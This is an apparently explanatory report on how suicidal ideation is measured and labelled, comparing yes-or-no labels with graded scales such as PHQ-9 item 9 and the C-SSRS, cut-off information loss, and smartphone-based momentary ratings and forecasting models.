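### What "any ideation" averages away

Researchers who merge the three positive answers replace three different risks with one average. The 2016 study gives exact counts for the first 30 days after each questionnaire, so the average is easy to work out.

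| Answer to item 9 | Questionnaires | Share of positive answers | Attempts within 30 days | Attempts per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,023,903 | – | 447 | 4.4 |
| Several days | 131,773 | 64% | 290 | 22.0 |
| More than half the days | 43,494 | 21% | 188 | 43.2 |
| Nearly every day | 29,138 | 14% | 220 | 75.5 |
| Any positive answer | 204,405 | 100% | 698 | 34.1 |

The pooled risk is the average of the three risks, weighted by how many people gave each answer:

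(0.645 × 22.0) + (0.213 × 43.2) + (0.143 × 75.5) ≈ 34 per 10,000.

The label assigns Mara a risk of 34, which matches none of the answers on the scale. People with her answer, "several days", had a risk of 22, so the label overstates her risk by about 55%. It assigns Tomas less than half the risk of people with his answer, "nearly every day".

The group whose risk is overstated makes up almost two-thirds of positive answers. The rest account for 408 of the 698 attempts that followed a positive answer.

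The average risk also depends on the mix of patients in the sample. If positive patients in another clinic split evenly between the three answers, their pooled risk would be about 47 per 10,000, even if each answer carried the same risk as before. A model's output of "ideation present" would then correspond to a different average risk in that clinic, but the label would not show the difference.

Merging the answers matters least when the goal is to separate everyone with ideation from everyone without it. On the counts above, item 9 has an AUC of 0.735 as a four-point score and 0.722 as a yes-or-no answer. The loss is small because five in six patients answered "not at all". Most of the comparisons that make up the AUC therefore involve that answer, and the yes-or-no version scores those comparisons the same way as the four-point version.

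Among patients who gave a positive answer, however, the frequency grade has an AUC of 0.63, while the binary label gives everyone the same value and so has an AUC of 0.5. A screening program could therefore report almost no loss from using a binary label, even though it doesn't help a clinician decide which flagged patient to call first.

### Where to put the line

The grades also let a health system choose its own cut-off. The 2016 counts give three options.

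| Cut-off | Share flagged | Share of 30-day attempts that followed a flag | Flagged questionnaires followed by an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Several days" or more | 16.6% | 61% | 1 in 293 |
| "More than half the days" or more | 5.9% | 36% | 1 in 178 |
| "Nearly every day" | 2.4% | 19% | 1 in 132 |

Organisations have used different frequency cutoffs. Until November 2020, the US veterans' health system counted any answer other than "not at all" as a positive screen, according to *VA’s implementation of universal screening and evaluation*. The trial in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* enrolled only patients who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day".

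Both choices are defensible, since a brief follow-up question takes little effort and an outreach program takes a lot. But Simon and colleagues warn against serving only the people at highest risk, because most attempts happen among the many people at medium risk. This supports a low cut-off, even with graded labels, since a service can contact everyone with a positive answer and still contact some of them sooner.

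### What a cut-off costs in general

Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when a cut-off is applied. Suppose ideation is a continuous trait X that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let D be the binary label, which is 1 for people above a cut-off c and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the share of people above c.

The covariance of X and D is the integral of x·φ(x) from c upwards, where φ is the height of the bell curve. That integral equals φ(c), the height of the curve at the cut-off. The variance of D is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the trait and its label:

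r(X, D) = φ(c) ÷ √(p(1 − p)).

If an outcome depends on X in a straight line, and the label has no information about the outcome beyond what X provides, then the label's correlation with the outcome is the trait's correlation multiplied by r(X, D). The share of the squared correlation that survives the cut is therefore

φ(c)² ÷ (p(1 − p)).

If the cut is at the median, c is 0, φ(c) is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the share is 0.159 ÷ 0.25, or 64%. If 10% are positive, c is 1.28 and φ(c) is 0.176, so the share is 34%.

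| Share labeled "present" | Example | Squared correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cut at the median | 64% |
| 16.6% | Any positive answer to item 9 in the 2016 study | 45% |
| 10% | – | 34% |
| 8.6% | Shin and Bae's cut-off in the Korean panel | 31% |
| 2.4% | Only "nearly every day" in the 2016 study | 14% |

For weak correlations, the number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the squared correlation, so a yes-or-no cut that keeps 34% of the squared correlation is about as harmful as discarding two-thirds of the participants. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle of the distribution. Because suicidal ideation is uncommon in most samples, researchers usually cut where the loss is large.

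The formula makes assumptions that may not hold for suicidal ideation. Nobody has shown that ideation follows a bell curve, and five in six patients in the 2016 study gave the same answer. The formula also compares the label with a perfect measurement of the trait, but item 9 allows only four answers, so some information is lost before anyone applies a cut-off. If risk jumped at a natural boundary and was flat on either side, a cut at that boundary would lose no information about risk.

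The 2016 counts allow a check that doesn't assume a bell curve. The four answers to item 9 explain about 0.20% of the variation in who attempted suicide within 30 days, and the yes-or-no version explains about 0.13%, roughly two-thirds as much. This loss is smaller than the formula's 45% would suggest because the comparison is with four answers instead of a perfect scale. Both percentages are tiny, as they usually are for events this rare, and no way of scoring item 9 would make it an accurate forecast for one person.

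### Why a better model doesn't bring the grades back

A larger model or more training data can't make up for a crude label. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gets its best possible training score by outputting the probability that the label is "present", given the input. More data and a better architecture bring the output closer to that probability, but not to the frequency of the thoughts, which the labels don't record.

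A classifier that could identify every positive patient with certainty would give Mara and Tomas the same score of 1. A weaker classifier might score Tomas higher if people with frequent thoughts give clearer signs of ideation, but that difference would come from the model's uncertainty and would shrink as the model improved. The input may well show how often the thoughts occur, for example in a sentence about having them every day, but training on a yes-or-no label doesn't teach the model to reflect frequency in its score.

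Some researchers discard the grades even when they rely on evidence that came from graded answers. *A Bayesian network analysis of psychosocial risk and protective factors* justifies using item 9 by its record of predicting attempts and deaths, but then codes every answer from 1 to 3 as 1.

### The teen questionnaire, where item 9 shrank

The most serious challenge to item 9 comes from *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 272,402 screenings of 130,028 patients aged 12 to 17 at outpatient clinics of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The teen version of the questionnaire adds four items, on depression in the past year, difficulty in daily life, serious suicidal thoughts in the past month, and any past suicide attempt. Within a year of their last screening, 549 patients had a first recorded suicide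 attempt.

On its own, a positive answer to item 9 was associated with 9.77 times the rate of attempts. When the model included all 13 items and the severity of the total score, the ratio fell to 1.27 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.67), which is compatible with no effect. The strongest predictors were past attempts (3.06) and depression in the past year (2.99), followed by serious suicidal thoughts in the past month (1.63).

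This is a harder test than the one in the 2016 study, because Simon and colleagues adjusted for the other depression answers but had no question about past attempts. If a clinic already asks about past attempts, a yes-or-no answer to item 9 seems to add little.

Tsui and colleagues converted each 0-to-3 answer to 0 or 1, to keep the number of parameters low and reduce overlap between variables, so the model never used the frequency of the thoughts. The 1.27 for item 9 therefore compares any thoughts with none, and doesn't show that frequency adds little. The model also included a yes-or-no question on nearly the same subject and a total score that already counted item 9's points, either of which could have lowered item 9's estimate.

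Frequency did matter elsewhere in the same paper. An answer of "nearly every day" had a positive predictive value of 4.8%, higher than any other single item or the usual screening rules, in a group where 0.4% made an attempt. It flagged very few patients, so it could not replace those rules. It is unknown whether "nearly every day" would still help predict attempts alongside a question about past attempts. The researchers could find out by refitting their model with all four answers.

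### People who answer "not at all"

The best argument against putting effort into graded measurement is that many people who attempt suicide do not give an answer above zero. In the 2016 study, 39% of attempts and 36% of suicide deaths within 30 days followed an answer of "not at all". Among the veterans, 71.6% of those who died by suicide had given that answer on their most recent questionnaire. That figure covers up to two years of follow-up, but the share was still 19 of 31 for deaths within 30 days.

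Results for adolescents vary with the sample. Flores, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Who Do Not Endorse Risk via the Patient Health Questionnaire*, studied young people with a history of depression who had filled in item 9 shortly before they harmed themselves or died by suicide. Of the 691 who had answered within the previous 30 days, 29% had scored 0, as had 32% of those who had answered within 90 days. In the 90-day group, patients seen in primary care had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 0. The Philadelphia study followed patients for a year and wasn't limited to those with depression. In that study, 67.9% of those who attempted suicide had reported no thoughts on item 9.

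People who answer "not at all" are at low risk, but they account for hundreds of attempts in the 2016 study, partly because more than a million of its questionnaires had that answer. Some of these people may have had no suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks and developed them afterwards. Others had them and didn't say so. Louzon and colleagues cite earlier research on veterans who denied suicidal thoughts because they found them shameful or too private to share with strangers, or because they worried about what would happen if they told someone.

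Patients outside the veterans' system also commonly conceal suicidal thoughts. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi, who lists fear of shame, of being accused of seeking attention, and of hospitalisation among the reasons. The fear of hospitalisation gives health systems a reason to be careful about how they respond to a positive answer, since a response that patients dread may lead more of them to answer zero.

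The broadest evidence comes from McHugh and colleagues, who pooled 70 studies of suicidal ideation and later suicide in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019). About 60% of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts when a psychiatrist or family doctor asked, according to Medical Xpress (2019), and only 1.7% of those who reported such thoughts died by suicide. McHugh and colleagues divided people only into those with ideation and those without, so the 1.7% is a pooled figure, like the 34 per 10,000 above, and does not show whether frequent thoughts carry more risk than rare ones. Grading can't help with the 60% who denied suicidal thoughts, because they would score zero on any scale.

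Suicidal ideation is also too common in psychiatric clinics for a yes-or-no label to be enough to decide which patients to prioritize. In *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, a study of 1,000 referrals to general adult psychiatry in Britain's National Health Service, 47.4% of patients reported suicidal ideation, as did 76.4% of emergency referrals. Suicide during an episode of care was rare, at 66 per 100,000 episodes. A graded label would at least divide the patients with ideation into smaller groups, though very few people even in the top group would die by suicide.

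Detailed questions can identify some people whom a single question misses because of its wording. For *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, then asked everyone about specific thoughts, from wishing to disappear to thinking that they should kill themselves. Of the 332 who had said no, 46 (14%) then reported having thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves, and another 38% reported passive thoughts. Some had probably taken the word "seriously" to exclude thoughts like theirs. Of those who had said yes, 9% reported nothing beyond passive thoughts. Follow-up questions help only when people are willing to answer them truthfully.

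## Do intensity, duration and control add anything?

Besides frequency, the C-SSRS rates features such as intent, duration and control. To find out whether these are worth recording, researchers have to compare people who all have suicidal ideation. They have mostly done so in hospitals, where such people are easy to find but often have severe ideation.

### The step to intent

In *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, Posner, Brown and colleagues (2011) reported the first test of their scale, in 124 adolescents who had made a suicide attempt, or had one interrupted, in the previous 90 days. At the start of a 24-week treatment study, interviewers rated the most severe ideation each adolescent had ever had. The odds of an attempt during the study were 45% higher for each standard deviation increase in severity.

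Posner and colleagues also compared adolescents who had reached level 4 or 5, where there is some intent to act, with those who had not. The odds of an actual, interrupted or aborted attempt during the study were 3.26 times as high in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 10.45). This estimate is very imprecise because only 15 adolescents had such an attempt. Posner and colleagues reported predictions only for severity, not for the intensity score.

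The comparison at level 4 also uses a yes-or-no label, but for "any intent to act" instead of "any ideation". It supports a better-placed cut-off at least as much as it supports a five-level scale. Posner and colleagues got comparable results from the full scale and the cut-off.

The same adolescents had also completed the Scale for Suicide Ideation, the older interview on which the Beck questionnaire is based. Neither its total score nor its questions about intent predicted attempts. Every adolescent who later attempted suicide had reported some intent, but it seems that most of the others had too.

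A rating of the worst point in someone's life can never go down, so someone who had a plan ten years ago and has since recovered gets the same grade as Tomas, who has a plan now.

Other studies suggest that a plan or intent matters. Dobin and Brent (2026), in *Which youth with suicidal ideation*, reviewed 52 studies of how people under 30 move from ideation to an attempt. In one study of adolescents seen in emergency departments, lifetime severity of ideation, past suicidal behaviour and a weak connection to school helped to predict an attempt within three months, even after the researchers accounted for recent ideation. In a survey of 6,483 American adolescents, 60.8% of those who had thought about suicide and made a plan had also made an attempt, compared with 20.4% of those who had thought about it without planning. That gap probably overstates how well a plan predicts an attempt, because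 the adolescents were recalling both, and some of the plans may have been part of the attempts.

In Columbia University's *Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER's*, the scale's developers summarise a Swedish study of suicide deaths among more than 18,000 psychiatric emergency patients. Patients who reported thoughts with a method, or any intent to act, had between two and almost four times the odds of dying by suicide. The association held over a week, a month and a year. But only 67 patients died by suicide, fewer than four in every thousand, so very few died even among those who gave these answers. The study's higher-risk group also includes thoughts with a method, which are level 3, whereas Posner's comparison starts at level 4.

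### When nearly everyone is at the top

Severity is less useful in a clinic where almost all patients are at the top of the scale. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (*Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, 2018) followed 804 adults who had a psychiatric emergency assessment at one of three Swedish hospitals after harming themselves. Within six months, 165 of them (20.5%) made a suicide attempt, including ten who died by suicide.

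The patients' average severity for the month before the assessment was 4.5 out of 5, and 86% were at level 4 or 5. With most patients near the maximum, the scale couldn't show differences between them, which is called a ceiling effect. High scores were likely in this group, since 83% had been brought to hospital by a suicide attempt, which by definition involves some wish to die.

Each extra level of severity multiplied the odds of an attempt by about 1.2, the same as for each step of frequency. The estimate for severity was less precise because so few patients were at the lower levels. After adjustment for age, sex and earlier attempts, its confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 1.4, so Lindh and colleagues could not distinguish it from no effect. Severity may still matter in such patients, but the scale does not separate those near the top well enough to show it.

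A binary label would have done even worse, because 775 of the 804 patients (96%) reported some ideation. The other 29 denied any in the past month, although 12 of them had just attempted suicide.

### What the intensity score adds

Lindh and colleagues expected the intensity items to vary more than severity, and the items did. The table shows how much each step up an item multiplied the odds of an attempt within six months, after the same adjustment.

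| C-SSRS intensity item | Odds ratio per step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1.2 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Duration | 1.2 | 1.03–1.3 |
| Controllability | 1.1 | 1.01–1.3 |
| Deterrents | 1.1 | 1.03–1.3 |
| Reasons | 1.1 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Total intensity score (per point) | 1.07 | 1.03–1.1 |

The paper's abstract lists controllability among the items with no association with later attempts, but its results show a weak one. Only the "reasons" item had no clear link.

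With an odds ratio of 1.07 per point, a patient who scored 20 on intensity would have about twice the odds of a patient who scored 10. Even so, the score was poor at telling individual patients apart, with an AUC of 0.62. Adding suicidal behaviour to make a total C-SSRS score raised the AUC only to 0.65.

With a cut-off of 18.5 points, the intensity score had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 57%. In this group, that means about 26% of flagged patients made an attempt, compared with about 16% of unflagged patients. Nearly three in four flagged patients made no recorded attempt, and a clinician could not safely send the unflagged patients home without support. Hospital care may have narrowed the gap between the two groups, since 93% of the patients were admitted after the assessment.

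Studies of younger patients have found similar small effects. Dobin and Brent report these odds ratios for the intensity score, which are probably also per point:

| Patients | Number | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric emergency patients aged 13–17 | 178 | 1.09 | 1.01–1.17 |
| Psychiatric emergency patients aged 15–24, among those with ideation | 473 in the whole study | 1.15 | 1.03–1.29 |
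| Outpatients aged 12–18, during treatment | 539 | 1.16 | 1.02–1.31 |

Matarazzo, Brown and colleagues found in *Predictive validity of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* that the score also predicted later attempts among 237 veterans who had been to a psychiatric emergency room. In *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of the C-SSRS across all ages. According to Dobin and Brent's summary of the results, severity predicted attempts, and intensity did so to a lesser extent. The link between intensity and later attempts therefore seems real, but it is weak.

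One reason may be that the total combines items that aren't closely related. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items of a scale rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.49 for the intensity items in the Swedish patients, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 in the three studies that Posner and colleagues analysed. Using the items separately avoids this problem.

### Control over the thoughts

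Rogers, Bozzay and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics*, did use these characteristics separately. They studied 249 adults who had recently left a psychiatric hospital in New England, most of whom had been admitted for suicidal ideation. During the hospital stay, interviewers asked each patient how frequent, long-lasting, intense and controllable their suicidal thoughts had been at the worst point of the past month. In the first three weeks after discharge, 34 of the 226 patients who returned for the first follow-up (15%) attempted suicide.

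With all four features in one model, only poor control was clearly linked to those attempts. Each step on the five-point control item multiplied the odds of an attempt by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.89), and adjusting for past attempts did not change this. If the ratio holds along the whole scale, a patient like Tomas, who could not control the thoughts at all, would have about ten times the odds of a patient like Mara, who could control them easily. The confidence interval for this comparison runs from twice the odds to about seventy times.

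The link had disappeared by the second follow-up, at six months. Of the 204 patients who returned, 54 reported an attempt since their previous assessment, and none of the four features clearly predicted these attempts. After adjustment for past attempts, poor control instead predicted lower odds of an attempt (odds ratio 0.68). Rogers and colleagues suggest that this reversal may be a statistical artefact, or that control may relate differently to risk over time.

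Part of the explanation could be that the ratings had gone out of date. Patients' control ratings in hospital had a correlation of 0.50 with their ratings three weeks later, but 0.33 with their ratings at six months. Ratings of frequency, duration and intensity were less stable, with no correlation between time points above 0.38 for any of these features.

Chance could also explain the result at three weeks. Rogers and colleagues tested four features at two follow-ups, which makes eight tests before any adjustment for past attempts. A strict correction for eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, and the three-week result had a p-value of 0.009. The study also recorded too few attempts (34) to rule out a moderate effect for the other features. The estimate for intensity, 2.40, was larger than the one for control, but its confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 10.89.

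In *Risk factors for the transition from suicide ideation to suicide attempt*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2018) studied 3,916 US Army soldiers who had thought about suicide at some point in their lives. Low control over the thoughts was among the strongest predictors of a first attempt, with odds ratios of 2.3 to 3.0 in Dobin and Brent's summary. Other strong predictors were having a suicide plan, recent onset of the plan or the ideation, and a habit of taking extreme risks. The finding about recent ideation conflicts with the expectation that risk rises with chronicity, since on that measure Tomas's three years of thoughts would indicate lower risk.

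According to Dobin and Brent, six of the soldiers' characteristics together reached an AUC of 0.93, far above the 0.62 in Sweden. Much of the difference may come from how the studies were designed. Nock and colleagues asked soldiers to recall their thoughts, and those who had attempted suicide may have remembered the thoughts as harder to control because of the attempt. The Swedish patients rated their thoughts before the attempts counted in the study, and each step of poor control multiplied their odds of an attempt by only 1.1 over six months.

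### Frequency over several years

Miranda, Ortin and colleagues (2014) followed American adolescents for a longer period, four to six years, and their results point to a different feature. According to Rogers and colleagues, frequency predicted later attempts even after adjusting for how recent, long-lasting and serious the thoughts had been. Dobin and Brent give odds ratios of 3.5 for frequent, 3.1 for serious and 2.3 for long-lasting ideation. Among adolescents with ideation, those whose thoughts lasted an hour or more had 3.6 times the odds of a later attempt, though the confidence interval starts at 1.0.

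Control mattered over weeks and frequency over years, but this difference could come from the people studied rather than the time span. The adolescents came from schools and the community, while Rogers and colleagues studied adults who had just left hospital. School samples also include many people with rare, brief thoughts, so frequency can better distinguish between participants. Among the inpatients, the average frequency was already 3.7 out of 5.

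Dobin and Brent draw a stronger conclusion than the adult studies would support. They name a plan or intent, long duration and poor control as the strongest predictors of moving from ideation to an attempt, ahead of psychiatric disorders. They could not pool the results because the 52 studies differed too much in design and measurement. Many of the studies compared people who had already made an attempt with people who had not, which can't show that a clinician would have seen the differences beforehand.

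### Two scales, two answers

Researchers who want a graded label also have to choose a scale, and the choice can change their results. McDonald, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence*, gave both the Beck scale and the SIDAS to 1,072 adults recruited online. They grouped participants by childhood experience: little adversity, violence between people, or both violence between people and cruelty to animals.

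Before adjustment, people in the third group scored higher than those in the first on both scales, by 0.97 standard deviations on the SIDAS and 0.68 on the Beck scale. After McDonald and colleagues adjusted for current distress, social support and background, the gap on the SIDAS shrank to 0.25 but remained statistically significant, while the gap on the Beck scale disappeared. The scale they used therefore determined whether they found a link between this kind of childhood adversity and worse suicidal ideation after adjustment.

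McDonald and colleagues offer three explanations. The SIDAS covers a longer period, so it picks up more people, with 36.9% of participants reporting some ideation on it compared with 24.3% on the Beck scale's screening questions. Its items focus more on what the thoughts are like to live with than on intent, and they allow more finely graded answers.

The result doesn't show which scale is better. Everyone answered at one point in time, so McDonald and colleagues could not test which scale predicts attempts. They also didn't test whether the adjusted gaps on the two scales differed significantly from each other. Current distress may be one way childhood adversity leads to suicidal ideation, in which case adjusting for distress removes part of adversity's effect.

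The two scales had a correlation of 0.69, so they share about half their variation. Posner and colleagues found some much weaker correlations when they compared the C-SSRS with other scales.

| Scales compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SIDAS and Beck scale | Online adults | 0.69 |
| C-SSRS severity and Scale for Suicide Ideation | Adult emergency patients | 0.69 |
| C-SSRS intensity and Scale for Suicide Ideation | Adult emergency patients | 0.34 |
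| C-SSRS severity and Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire–Junior | Depressed adolescents | 0.36 |
| C-SSRS intensity and Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire–Junior | Depressed adolescents | 0.23 |

The figures for depressed adolescents are probably low because that trial excluded anyone the investigators considered a suicide risk, which left little ideation to compare. The emergency patients had no such restriction, but the C-SSRS intensity score still shared only about 12% of its variation with the older scale. A model trained to reproduce one of these scores would learn something different from a model trained on another, even if both outputs were called a "suicidal ideation score".

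### Which grade, for whom

A graded measure is most useful where a yes-or-no screen no longer separates people. Dobin and Brent cite a study of young people in emergency departments that compared the four-question Ask Suicide-Screening Questions with CASSY, a computerised test that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The researchers measured how well each predicted a suicide attempt within three months.

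| Reason for the visit | AUC, yes-or-no questions | AUC, CASSY |
|---|---|---|
| Medical complaint | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mental health complaint | 0.57 | 0.72 |

A few yes-or-no questions did nearly as well as the longer test, CASSY, among young people who came for medical reasons, but little better than guessing among those who came for mental health reasons. Grading alone may not explain CASSY's advantage, because the two tools ask different questions and Brent holds a patent on CASSY.

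In a general psychiatric or emergency clinic, where patients are spread across the levels of severity, the most useful detail to add is whether the person has any intent to act or a plan. The evidence covers periods from a week to about a year and a half. It doesn't show that each of the five C-SSRS levels has a distinct risk, so two or three categories with well-chosen cutoffs might work as well.

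After self-harm, nearly everyone is already in the top category. Frequency and duration add a little information over six months, but not enough to decide who gets care. For people leaving a psychiatric hospital, a question about control takes a few seconds and may help over the next three weeks, though another study needs to confirm this. A clinic that uses it should ask again at each contact, because a rating from the ward is a poor guide to the patient's state six months later. Frequency has the best evidence over several years, which comes from adolescents outside hospital.

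Different features are useful for different patients and time spans, so a dataset that keeps each answer and its date is more useful than one that keeps only a total.

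## What does one label miss about change over time?

A label without a date can miss suicidal thoughts that come and go within hours if the person is asked at a quiet moment. It can also be "present" at every visit for someone who has had the same thoughts for years, which is the same label a person would get if their first crisis began yesterday. Researchers study short-term changes with smartphones and long-term ones with repeated surveys.

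### Thoughts that change within hours

Ecological momentary assessment means sending short questions to a person's phone, usually several times a day. In *Don't Miss the Moment*, Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022) found 23 studies that used it to research suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In a review, Kleiman and Nock conclude from such studies that suicidal thoughts typically come in short episodes that start quickly.

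Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, followed two groups: for 28 days, 54 adults from online forums who had attempted suicide in the past year, and during their hospital stay, 36 psychiatric inpatients. Four times a day, at random moments four to eight hours apart, an app asked participants how strong their desire to kill themselves was right now, how strong their intention was, and how well they could resist the urge. In the online group, the three answers added up to a score from 0 to 12.

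About 29% of ratings in the first group and 28% in the second differed from the next rating by at least one standard deviation of that person's own ratings, and almost everyone had at least one such change. This measure makes the variation, which Kleiman and colleagues call dramatic, look larger than it is. If a person's ratings were independent draws from a bell curve, the difference between consecutive ratings would have a standard deviation √2 (about 1.41) times that of the ratings themselves, and 48% of pairs would differ by at least one standard deviation of the ratings. Real ratings include many zeros and don't follow a bell curve, but 29% is well below 48%, which suggests that ideation partly carries over from one prompt to the next.

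A more informative measure is the share of variation in ratings that comes from changes within individuals rather than differences between them. That share was 47% in the first group and 33% among the inpatients. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time* reports similar shares from a study by Hallensleben and colleagues, 25% for passive ideation and 36% for active ideation. Some of this variation is probably measurement error, since people don't use a rating scale with perfect consistency. Even so, a label given once per person leaves out a quarter to a half of the variation in these ratings.

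The phone data have gaps too, because participants answered only about 62% of prompts and nobody knows how they felt when they didn't answer. When Kleiman and colleagues tried to predict the next rating from the current one, they could use only 1,396 of the first group's 2,891 answers. Hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden rose and fell with ideation, but they didn't help predict the next rating once the current level of ideation was known.

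The lowest answer on the scale was "not strong at all", which could mean either very faint thoughts or none. A researcher who wanted a yes-or-no label from these data would have to decide which it meant.

### Same average, different pattern

Two people can have the same average level of ideation but very different patterns. Suppose one person's four ratings are 0, 4, 0 and 4, and another's are 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both have an average of 2 and the same standard deviation. To tell them apart, researchers use the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD):

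RMSSD = √(average of (next rating − current rating)²).

The first person's differences are 4, −4 and 4, so their RMSSD is 4. The second person's differences are 0, 4 and 0, so their RMSSD is about 2.3. A single label for the whole period would be "present" for both people.

In *Digital Phenotyping of Suicidal Thoughts*, a second analysis of most of the same participants, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues sorted people into profiles using the average and maximum of their answers, two measures of variability, and the share of answers above zero. They found five profiles among the 51 people who had recently attempted suicide and had enough data.

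| Profile | People | Average (0–12) | RMSSD | Answers above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, steady | 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 29% |
| Low, moderately variable | 15 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Moderate, highly variable | 14 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 59% |
| High, steady | 4 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 100% |
| High, highly variable | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 95% |

A question about how someone feels right now would miss people in the low, steady profile about seven times in ten. Three of the four people in the high, steady profile had attempted suicide in the month before the study, compared with nobody in the high, highly variable one. But four people are too few to generalize from, and the attempts came before the ratings, so the attempts may have led to the steady thoughts. Kleiman and colleagues also found five profiles among 32 inpatients and describe the pattern as the same, although the two sets differ in places, such as a moderate,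 steady profile that appeared only among the inpatients.

Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024), in *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, tested whether such profiles predict later attempts. The Dutch team followed 82 adults with a recent suicide attempt or active ideation. Participants received four prompts a day for 21 days and answered 78% of them, then received a weekly question about attempts for a year. This time the analysis produced three profiles.

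| Profile | People | Prompts with active ideation | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High intensity, moderately variable | 20 | 95% | 4 of 11 |
| Moderate intensity, highly variable | 27 | 34% | 3 of 11 |
| Low intensity, steady | 35 | 7% | 0 of 14 |

Out of about 84 prompts in three weeks, 95% is about 80 and 7% is about 6. If a clinician had asked everyone at the end whether they had thought of killing themselves during that time, people at both extremes could truthfully have said yes.

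The last column covers only 36 people. Kivelä and colleagues included everyone who reported an attempt, but included others only if they stayed until the end of the year. This avoids counting dropouts as people who made no attempt, but it also makes attempts look more common than they were. Seven people reported an attempt, which is 19% of the 36 but 10% of the 72 who started the follow-up. All seven had also attempted suicide before the study, and a past attempt predicted a new one better than the profile did.

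The same study shows that the choice of cut-off matters even for momentary ratings. People in the low, steady profile had passive ideation above zero at 81% of prompts. The passive score averaged ratings of the desire to die and the desire to live, with the second rating reversed, so any answer short of the strongest possible desire to live put the score above zero. Many people who have never had suicidal thoughts would probably score above zero on an ordinary bad day.

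### Forecasting the next day

Ideation partly carries over from one day to the next, so the simplest forecast is that tomorrow will be like today. Kentopp and colleagues used this forecast as a benchmark for their models of next-day passive ideation in adolescents who had left a psychiatric hospital. Predicting each day's ideation from the previous day's frequency rating gave an AUC of 0.83. Their best model, a fairly simple regression that limits the influence of weak predictors, reached 0.90, but much of that accuracy comes from day-to-day persistence, which does not require machine learning to predict. Without the information collected in hospital, the model had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 87%.

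Adding each adolescent's hospital data, including depression, hopelessness and past attempts, made no difference, even in the first days after discharge. The researchers tested each model on adolescents who were not in its training data. However, a high AUC across many people and days may partly reflect the difference between adolescents who have ideation most days and those who rarely do, which is easier to predict than the day on which one adolescent's thoughts will return.

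The adolescents completed 74% of the daily surveys and reported passive ideation on 729 days. Kentopp and colleagues give this as 33% of all the days in the study, but it is about 45% of the days with a completed survey. With ideation this common, roughly four in five of the model's flags would be correct.

The finding that duration was the strongest predictor is less secure. To keep the survey short, the researchers didn't ask how long passive thoughts had lasted on days when an adolescent also reported active ideation. This left 82% of the duration values missing. The researchers estimated these from the frequency rating, so the duration measure that predicted the next day's ideation mostly reflected frequency.

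Kentopp and colleagues predicted only whether ideation would be present. In *Identifying momentary suicidal ideation using machine learning in patients at high-risk*, Bozzay, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models to classify the presence, duration and intensity of ideation in 257 psychiatric inpatients who answered phone prompts for three weeks. The models classified all three about equally well, so using a more detailed target did not clearly reduce accuracy in this group. The risk factors that were useful varied with the characteristic being classified.

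Models worked best with both the initial assessment and the phone data, unlike in the adolescent study. Bozzay and colleagues identified ideation as it occurred, while Kentopp and colleagues forecast it a day ahead. An initial assessment may help identify current ideation but add little to a next-day forecast if a person's recent ratings are already available.

Phone data can also help a clinic detect ideation at the next appointment. *Deep Sequential Models for Suicidal Ideation from Multiple Source Data* (Peis, Olmos and colleagues, 2019) used records from 1,023 patients in Madrid who had answered questions about mood and well-being on their phones at least three times. The model used two recurrent neural networks, which process data in sequence. One processed the patient's earlier visits and the other processed the phone answers, and their combined output predicted whether the clinician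 would record suicidal ideation at each visit. Sensitivity rose from 48% with medical records alone to 68% when the phone answers were added. Peis and colleagues judged the models mainly by sensitivity, so the gain may have come with more false alarms. The model also used information from between visits to predict the clinician's yes or no, a label that doesn't describe what happened in that time.

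Most phone studies last only a few weeks because frequent questions are a burden. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (2026) describes a six-month study of outpatients at high risk in Madrid. The study kept the burden low by asking two to four questions a day, drawn at random from a pool of 34. If each question is equally likely, any one of them comes up every 8 to 17 days on average, too seldom to follow changes within a day.

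### Acute and chronic suicidality

Clinicians use "acute" for a sudden state in which suicide feels immediate, often after a stressful event, and "chronic" for ideation that lasts for months or years. Vanhie, Verdegem and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness* and add that chronic ideation is associated with compulsive patterns of thinking. Someone can be in both states at once, for example when a person with chronic ideation enters an acute crisis.

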